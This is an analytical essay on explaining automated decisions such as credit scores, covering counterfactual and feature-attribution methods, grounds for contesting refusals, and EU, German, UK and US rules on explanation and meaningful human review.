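An applicant at 0.20 is refused a loan and learns from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough. If applicants at 0.20 and 0.26 are so similar that they should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. The refusal at 0.20 was right, and the mistake is the loan at 0.26.

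LIME provides even weaker evidence. For the person at 0.60, it correctly shows that a higher value of the feature lowers the model's score. A higher value should raise the score, so some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, yet every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is correct. We can safely infer even that some probabilities are wrong only if LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely.

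Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a set of facts that leads the model to the same decision for nearly all files that share them. In the German data, one anchor combined the state of the applicant's current account with a loan term of more than 31 months. The model refused all 83 past applicants who fitted that description. Suppose someone knows that people with enough savings should get long loans anyway, and that ten of the 83 had enough. The model was then wrong about those ten, but that doesn't help the other 73. Each of the ten could make a good case from the savings rule and their own file, without the anchor.

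In each example, the explanation shows that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case. Most models make such mistakes, so a lender could admit this one and still stand by the refusal. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but a lender can have a good legal reason to treat them differently.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

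Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that count against the decision itself. The table applies them to the applicant who scored 0.78.

| Evidence | The refused loan | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | Of 100 equally accurate models, 40 would lend, including one that scores the applicant 0.82 | The results from a random sample of such models |
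| Wrong data | The file shows zero months of credit history instead of 120, and the corrected score is 0.83 | The data the lender used, and a chance to rerun the model |
| Neglected facts | The applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the form has no space for it | Someone at the lender who will consider new evidence |

Equally good models can disagree because developers make arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training. If the right decision is to lend, the 60 models that refuse are wrong, and if it is to refuse, the 40 that lend are wrong. A model drawn at random from this group therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about the applicant, and so does the lender's model unless the lender has a good reason to prefer it.

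A single model with a score of 0.82 proves much less. If the other 99 refuse, the guaranteed chance of error is only 1 per cent, so the applicant needs to see a random sample and not one favourable result. The guaranteed figure can never exceed 50 per cent, because it is always the smaller of the two shares, so disagreement between models cannot show that a refusal was probably wrong. It can show that the refusal was arbitrary, which is a good reason to look at it again, but it will not reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as reading a blank field as zero.

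An applicant has a stronger case when the data are wrong. If the applicant proves they have 120 months of credit history and the lender's own model then gives them 0.83, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its model, which would undermine the refusal anyway. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data about them and run a limited number of alternative files through the model.

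Neglected facts are different because the model may have made the best possible use of the information it had. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They support it with a proof that, with ideal predictions, more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The proof works for a decision threshold of 0.5 but not for the lender's threshold of 0.80. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 0.81 chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 38 default. New evidence then divides them into 100 with a 0.79 chance and 100 with a 0.83 chance. The lender now refuses the first group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 17 of whom default, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 38 to 96.

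However, the lender's profit has risen from 10,000 to 15,000, because a default costs it four times what a good loan earns. The principle therefore still holds if one counts the cost of mistakes instead of their number. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the job contract, so the applicant has to argue that the contract raises their chance of repaying above 0.80, and the two sides end up negotiating.

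None of this evidence requires anyone to understand how the model arrived at 0.78. A lender could therefore use an opaque system and still meet much of Vredenburgh's demand that people be able to correct mistakes. This would not satisfy Sarid and Ben-Zvi, because an applicant who finds no mistake would still not know why the lender refused them. Providing the evidence would also be expensive, since the lender would have to train many models, reveal some commercial information and pay staff to read new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence, the right to contest a decision would be practically meaningless.

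### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote give counterfactual explanations a larger role, partly because they require only enough information to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues require enough to overturn the decision. If an applicant learns that they would have got a loan by asking for slightly more money, a sensible lender would look at the file again, even though this doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

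Counterfactuals are most powerful when they concern something the decision-maker has no right to consider. Suppose Kenji does not get a job and learns that he would have got it if he had been white. He can object whether or not he would have been good at the job. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections like this, so their proof does not count against his complaint.

Other people need more than the counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his disorder caused the result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts or income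 wrongly. A counterfactual might happen to mention the ratio of her debts to her income, but it would be simpler for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

The person also has to receive the right counterfactual, and there may be many. A model might still reject a woman from an ethnic minority if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone has to test both changes together to find this. With $n$ yes-or-no characteristics, there are $2^n-1$ combinations of changes, or 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten. A decision-maker that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant from abroad about the 2,000 of debt and never mention credit history.

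Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own questions and ask the model several, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model, so the two groups disagree less about remedies than about what a counterfactual proves. The applicant from abroad might need to ask only what the score would be with 120 months of credit history, but they would have to know to ask about credit history.

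### When an explanation discourages an appeal

An explanation may make people less inclined to challenge a bad decision, even if it also helps them to do so, as all these proposals assume. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales. Explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22. The intention to appeal was 5.26 among people given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

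People's sense that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, sees explanations as a way for courts to show that they take people's concerns seriously. The finding also fits Sarid and Ben-Zvi's view that giving reasons is a form of respect, though they hold that the reasons must help the person understand why the decision went against them. The general account of how the AI worked could show at most that the system was usually reliable, yet it lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the account of the recommendation did.

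Participants only imagined losing, and they reported whether they intended to appeal, not whether they did. The reported averages also combine people who have good grounds for an appeal with people who don't, so they cannot show whether fewer appeals are a benefit. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, and an appeal court would reverse 100 of the rulings.

| What losing parties receive | Appeals with good grounds (of 100) | Appeals without (of 900) | Total appeals | Share that succeed |
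|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |
| An explanation that only reassures | 45 | 405 | 450 | 10% |
| An explanation that helps people judge their case | 80 | 250 | 330 | 24% |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. The reassuring one spares the courts 135 hopeless cases, but 15 more people accept a ruling they could have had reversed. The informative one saves more work and leads to the correction of 20 more mistakes. A court that measured only trust and the number of appeals might count both as successes.

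*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) bases litigants' rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. By that standard, a court should check whether the number of successful appeals falls after it introduces explanations, and have someone review a random sample of unappealed rulings.

A lender could run the same check on its refusal letters. If the applicant from abroad reads that the system considers dozens of factors and is right 92 per cent of the time, they will probably give up. They will know which documents to send if they read instead that the lender found no credit history and counted this as zero months.

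## What explanations does the law require?

Laws in the United States and the European Union (EU) differ in what triggers a duty to explain, what the explanation must contain and what excuses a company from giving one. In the United States, a lender that counted an applicant's missing credit history as zero months could probably give "length of credit history" as its reason, without mentioning how it treated the missing history. In the EU, the duty depends on how much of the decision was automated, what the person applied for and, under one rule, whether they have already lost a contract.

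### From French courts to the GDPR

The European rules go back to a French data protection act of January 1978. It barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality as a basis for any decision that assessed their behaviour. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The act also gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

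In 1995 an EU directive extended similar rights to all member states, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept them. Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has agreed to. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

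The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which is not legally binding by itself. In a widely read 2017 paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The EU's highest court has since ruled that people do have this right, after first settling who makes the decision when a lender relies on a credit score.

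### When a score is already a decision

After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This left her with nobody to ask, because the lender had made a decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed that it had not decided anything. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the calculation of a score as a decision in itself if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

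The duty therefore applies only when software alone has made a decision that significantly affects the person. The UK now has its own rules on how much a human decision-maker, such as a loan officer, must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated.

The ruling gave people someone to ask for an explanation, but it also affected scoring itself. If a score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 bans it unless an exception applies, so credit bureaus now needed a legal basis for scoring people at all.

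### "Actually applied"

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The bureau told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain her score. The ruling was final, but the bureau sent nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing it decided that CK had already received enough information.

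The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

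The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness. An explanation based on features the model doesn't use would not meet it. The bureau also had to explain why CK's actual rating was so much worse than the one it had described to her.

The judges then weakened this requirement somewhat by suggesting that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so a lender might try to satisfy the law with a letter telling the applicant from abroad only about the 2,000 of debt. A national court might reject the letter, because the judges said only that such information could be enough. They also based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision, and the applicant cannot contest a mistake that the letter leaves out.

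A separate part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data whether or not anyone has made an automated decision about them. The applicant from abroad could use this right to find the blank field in their file. But the copy might not show that the model treats a blank as zero, which is the reason for the refusal.

### Can a company refuse because its method is secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that any further detail would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied people access where this would compromise a company's secrets. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot have such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

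This helps with the Austrian court's question of how anyone could tell whether the bureau's explanation was true. The court's expert wanted the bureau to disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. CK has no automatic right to see other people's scores, but a judge can examine them for her.

The arrangement is much less useful to someone who cannot afford a long dispute. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the final ruling in Austria and the EU judgment. Secrecy should rarely be a real obstacle, because the law does not require disclosure of the formula. A competitor would learn very little about a lender's model from a letter saying that the model counts blank credit histories as zero.

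### What the October 2026 rulings gave each side

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both EU judgments on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter at issue in one of them. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed on about him over the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain the variation.

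An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell a man how it weighted the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly", and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, or roughly how informative it is. SCHUFA appealed, and the federal judges set the order aside and sent the case back to Dresden, along with three other cases.

| Issue | What SCHUFA gained | What the claimants gained |
|---|---|---|
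| Outcome | It does not have to disclose anything more for now | They can rewrite their claims and try again in Dresden |
| When the right arises | Only when another company relied mainly on the score in deciding about a contract | If a refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score, courts presume that the score was decisive |
| Content | No formula, no list of every step, and no duty under the GDPR to explain the *Aussagekraft* | If the right applies, the 2023 letters were not enough; SCHUFA must explain how it rates and weights each type of data, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores |
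| Secrecy | A court may still protect particular secrets after weighing both sides' interests | SCHUFA cannot refuse merely by saying that its method is secret |
| "Base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person concerned | Outside the right, if SCHUFA never sends it to anyone else | Dresden must check whether that is true |

Lawyers have described the rulings in almost opposite ways. Schebitz (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that they bring higher hurdles for consumers, while Pfitzer thinks they make it considerably easier to prove a claim. Both are right because they compare the rulings with different earlier judgments. Claimants are worse off than they were after the Dresden court's judgment, which had not required any harm, but better off than under the approach of six other appeal courts, which had required more proof than an outsider could usually obtain. Rijo (2026)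 says in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the federal judges named these six courts.

The presumption matters because a refused customer cannot see how the bank made its decision. Suppose SCHUFA sends a bank a customer's score and the bank refuses the customer a loan two days later. The customer has to prove only those two events, and SCHUFA then has to produce evidence that the score was not decisive. Pointing to banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves is not enough, because that duty does not show how much weight the bank gave the score.

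The judges also thought that "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* were too vague for a court order. CK's case shows why precision matters. She won a final ruling that entitled her to meaningful information, but the enforcing authority then decided that she already had it. An order for "the weights of the five most influential criteria" would be much harder to evade.

### Does someone have to be harmed first?

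Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, credits the federal judges with stopping banks and SCHUFA from referring customers back and forth to each other. She objects that people who only want to know how SCHUFA rates them must wait until they have lost a loan or a flat. She argues that this turns a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage after the event.

The objection is strongest for people who are planning ahead, and Vredenburgh thinks helping people plan is half of what explanations are for. Someone who intends to apply for a mortgage next year could use an explanation now to correct a mistake or pay off the right debt. On the federal judges' reading, they would have to apply and be turned down before they could ask for one. SCHUFA says the base score exists only to inform the people it describes, yet they have the weakest claim to an explanation of it.

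However, the judges were interpreting a provision about automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and a score that nobody has used may not have affected anyone yet. A right to advance information would more naturally come from a legislature than from a court's reading of Article 15, and German legislators have now created one.

A new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. Its text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report that recommended it in April. Anyone who calculates scores about a person's future behaviour for contract decisions must, on request, disclose the data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential criteria, the score's informative value (*Aussagekraft*), and who received it. Under the committee's text, the person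 can ask without having received an adverse decision. The text also requires companies to keep the necessary information for a year, so that they cannot delete it before anyone asks.

Section 37a therefore addresses much of Hubrig's criticism in Germany, though not in countries that have only the GDPR. It may also revive the drafting problem, because it uses both expressions that the federal judges found too vague. Claimants may still have to specify how many criteria they want to know about.

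The committee's text also forbids companies to use certain data in these scores, including age, sex, address and payments into and out of bank accounts. This ban doesn't depend on applicants discovering the problem from an explanation. A lender whose model uses age would have to remove it, regardless of what the lender tells applicants in its letters.

The committee expected about 20,000 people a year to challenge decisions based on scores. It allowed 15 minutes of staff time for each challenge, which costs €8.50 at its assumed wage of €34 an hour. Fifteen minutes might be enough to correct a blank field, but probably not to consider whether a new job contract makes an applicant a better risk.

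### When a person takes part in the decision

If a loan officer considers a software-generated score along with other evidence and makes a real decision, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply. Two newer EU laws can require an explanation even when software did not make the decision alone.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Because the duty falls on the lender, it cannot send the applicant to a credit bureau for the explanation. The lender will need to get enough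 information from the bureau to explain a score it bought.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

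The explanation required by Article 86 comes closer to accountability than a list of influential features does, because the organisation has to say what the software contributed and what its staff did. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For a consumer loan, it will often add little to the Consumer Credit Directive. It should matter more when an official rejects someone's benefit claim after reading an AI system's recommendation.

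The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. The AI Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission's original proposal applied the postponement to the chapter that defines high-risk systems and regulates their makers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the proposal did not move its date.

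On that wording, the right has formally applied since August, but a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the definition takes effect. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, which anyone can read. The lender's argument seems slightly stronger because the postponed rules also exempt some listed systems that pose little risk, so being on the list is not always enough. Until a court decides, applicants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

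### American credit notices

American law requires an explanation in many more cases, but the explanation can be much shorter. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request those reasons. This rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that its internal policy required a refusal.

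Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 12 points for credit history, 10 for debts and 9 for income, and the applicant received 3, 7 and 11. The applicant fell nine points short on credit history and three on debts, so the lender would list credit history first and debts second.

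Lenders may also compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, which could produce a different order. Both methods suit a system that adds up points. With an opaque model, the lender first has to estimate each factor's contribution, for example with SHAP, so the reasons are no more reliable than that estimate. The regulation contains no exception for trade secrets or for models too complicated to explain.

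According to the commentary, the lender must give its actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to repayment. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. This makes the notice easy to produce and hard to avoid, but the applicant will not learn from it that the system misread a blank field.

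If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau, and it entitles the applicant to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. An applicant who saw that the report left out ten years of foreign loans would know what to tell the lender, although the bureau might have no way to add them.

### Software that advises doctors

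Under American device law, whether a regulator must examine medical software depends partly on whether the software explains its recommendations. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some programs that advise health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the program when diagnosing or treating a patient. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, even if a professional can review the basis for their recommendations.

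A program that recommends an antibiotic and shows the test results and guideline behind the recommendation could be exempt from regulation as a device. One that gives a patient's risk of sepsis without showing the basis for the figure would not. Its maker could still sell it as a device, but would usually have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective. Explanation and evidence of reliability are therefore partly alternatives under this law, because a doctor who can check the advice does some of the work that the regulator would otherwise do.

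This is reasonable only if doctors do check, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they check well enough. The statute concerns what the software enables a professional to do, so a program can meet the test without evidence that busy clinicians use the information. The provision also gives patients no right to see the basis for the advice.

### California from January 2027

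The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations come closer to the European approach. From 1 January 2027, they will apply to businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or lending. A business must tell people about the technology before using it. On request, it must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output in its decision.

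People can also opt out in many cases, although a business can sometimes instead let them appeal to a person with the power to change the decision. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets in its explanation. Unlike in the EU, it does not have to give the claimed secret to a court or regulator before withholding it, so the applicant may have to take its word that the secret exists.

The mention of lending is a little misleading. California's privacy act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, which includes most of what people give a bank when they apply for a consumer loan. So a rejected job applicant will often have a right to more information than a rejected borrower.

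### One refusal, six letters

The table applies these rules to the applicant who scored 0.78 when the lender required 0.80. Each draft is roughly the minimum a careful lender should send, assuming the rule applies and, except in the American case, that the applicant has asked.

| Rule | Trigger | Draft explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Software alone made the decision | "Our software used your income, debts and credit history to estimate a 78 per cent chance that you would repay. We require 80 per cent. It counted your missing credit history as zero months, which lowered the estimate most. With 120 months, the estimate would have been 83 per cent." |
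| Germany, section 37a | The lender calculated a score for a contract decision | The same data and criteria, plus: "Credit history, debts and income influenced your score in the ratio 7 to 5 to 4. About 78 in 100 past borrowers with this score repaid, but few of them had lived abroad. We have not sent the score to anyone else." |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involved automated processing | "A program estimated your chance of repaying at 78 per cent, and our loan officer refused the loan because we require 80. The program has no foreign records and may underestimate people who have moved here. Send us yours and a member of staff will review the decision." |
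| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relied on a high-risk system's output | "An AI system estimated your chance of repaying. A loan officer read your file, accepted the estimate and refused the loan. The main grounds were a short credit history and your existing debts." |
| US Regulation B | The lender refused credit | "Length of credit history. Amount of existing debt." |
| California's regulations | Technology replaced human decision-making, and no exemption applies | "We use software to decide who gets a loan. It calculated a score of 0.78 from your income, debts and credit history, and we refuse applications below 0.80." |

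The first three letters would let the applicant find the mistake, but only because this lender is candid. The sentence about foreign records in the third letter reflects the directive's requirement to explain the risks of automated processing. No court has yet said how specific a lender must be about those risks.

The American notice is the least informative, but the lender must send it without being asked. Everyone refused credit in the United States should therefore at least learn that they are entitled to reasons, whereas an applicant who has never heard of the GDPR will not write to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A short notice that every refused applicant receives may lead to more corrections than a detailed letter that hardly anyone requests.

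### Where no explanation is due

None of these letters has to justify the 0.80 threshold. Some would reveal it, but no rule discussed here clearly entitles the applicant to know that the lender counts a default as four times as costly as a missed good loan, or who decided that. The Court of Justice requires companies to explain how they used someone's personal data, but the cost of a default is not personal data about the applicant. A credit bureau could not explain the threshold, because its customers set it.

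People who get what they asked for usually have no right to reasons either. An applicant approved for a loan at a high interest rate might wrongly think there is nothing to question. Article 86 also does not cover most AI systems that read scans or diagnose disease, because EU law regulates them as medical devices and they are not on the list the article refers to. Medical law may still entitle a patient to an explanation from their doctor, but it would cover the treatment and its risks, not how the software reached its result.

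The GDPR's right to an explanation also does not apply when a person has genuinely made the decision. For consumer loans, the new directive provides a right to an explanation even then. A landlord who looks at a bureau's score, meets the applicant and then chooses someone else may not owe the applicant an explanation under any of these rules. The bureau can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the meeting mattered more than the score.

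## When is a machine-advised decision still a person's own judgement?

Judgement means weighing considerations and standing by the result. A loan officer who takes four seconds to confirm a model's recommendation to refuse an application has not done this, because nobody can weigh a loan file in that time, although the lender can truthfully say that a person approved the refusal. Regulators and courts in several countries have tried to define what more the officer would have to do.

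### More than a token review

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp every output, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). On their reading, human involvement must be meaningful, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule the model, or who sees the score but not the file, does not meet this standard.

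In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

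The fine does little to show where token review ends and meaningful review begins. The CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart and refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the appeal court finds that employees reviewed some of these cases, it may have to decide how much they needed to do.

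Article 22 may change. In its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed to clarify that a company may automate a decision that meets the article's conditions even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing article continues to apply.

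### Britain's new rules

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way if they provide the safeguards listed in Article 22C, but Article 22B sets tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

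Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when a decision is made without meaningful human involvement, people have a right to information about it, to make representations, to have a human intervene and to contest the result. They lose these particular rights once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome.

Suppose two councils use the same tool to assess applications for housing support. The first lets the tool decide, so everyone it refuses has the Article 22C rights. In the second, an official spends ten minutes on each file and agrees with the tool's recommendation 98 times out of 100. If that review is meaningful, the second council's applicants have none of those rights, despite the high rate of agreement. They can still challenge the council under ordinary public law, but they need grounds to do so.

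### What an official has to find out

Huq finds that ground in a 1970s dispute about schools. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils before the school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

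When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

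An official who reads that a benefit claim carries a "high risk of fraud" can make both mistakes. The official has to decide whether the claimant is entitled to the money, and cannot do so from the risk rating alone. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty to inquire covers the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the official must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. The law firm Browne Jacobson takes a similar view in *AI in local decision making*, warning that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where important inputs came from or how good they were.

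English courts do not enforce this duty very strictly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that the choice of what to investigate is mainly the authority's. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority that relies substantially on a tool may be acting irrationally if it knows nothing about the tool's reliability. He also cites a 2019 ruling that relevant information becomes more important as an authority's discretion widens.

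Huq's argument works well against an authority that never asked how accurate its tool was. Craig's concern is more serious if the authority did ask, and the supplier replied that the tool was right 93 per cent of the time. That figure could hide much lower accuracy for some groups, such as people with foreign records. A court applying the existing standard might accept the figure, while a stricter court would want to know whether anyone had checked the tool's accuracy for the claimant's group.

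An individual official cannot run such tests, so the authority has to run them and tell its officials which kinds of case the tool handles badly. An official who knows only the overall figure has no reason to look harder at one file than another. The Tameside duty binds public authorities, so a private lender has no equivalent duty to its applicants.

### Reasons for someone else to sign

A language model can also write the official's reasons. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

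People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes 36 minutes. In five minutes, a referee could read a short draft ruling but could not check it against the transcript. A referee who had conducted the hearing might remember enough to notice a mistake, but anyone else would have little information besides the draft. The plan also made agreeing easier than disagreeing, because a referee who changed the recommendation would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

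Experts warned that a claimant in Nevada might be unable to overturn a ruling that rested on an invented fact, because a court there cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. This worry is realistic given reports, cited by Pasquale, that staff of two federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

Pasquale would object to the arrangement even if every fact were correct, because he thinks the decision-maker has a duty to think about the case and cannot delegate it. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a plan to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, which a group of First Nations women had opposed, saying the land was sacred. The law required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary of important ones. Justice Burchett said that the minister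 could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

British asylum officials may face a similar problem, since one of the AI tools available to them summarises interviews. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) identifies a risk that inaccurate information will become part of decisions, and finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions.

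Pasquale does not expect officials to read everything. In another Australian case, where the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, he would require the minister to consider only the core arguments and the points that might decide the case. He also accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as an online fishing licence, provided people can appeal to a human without much delay.

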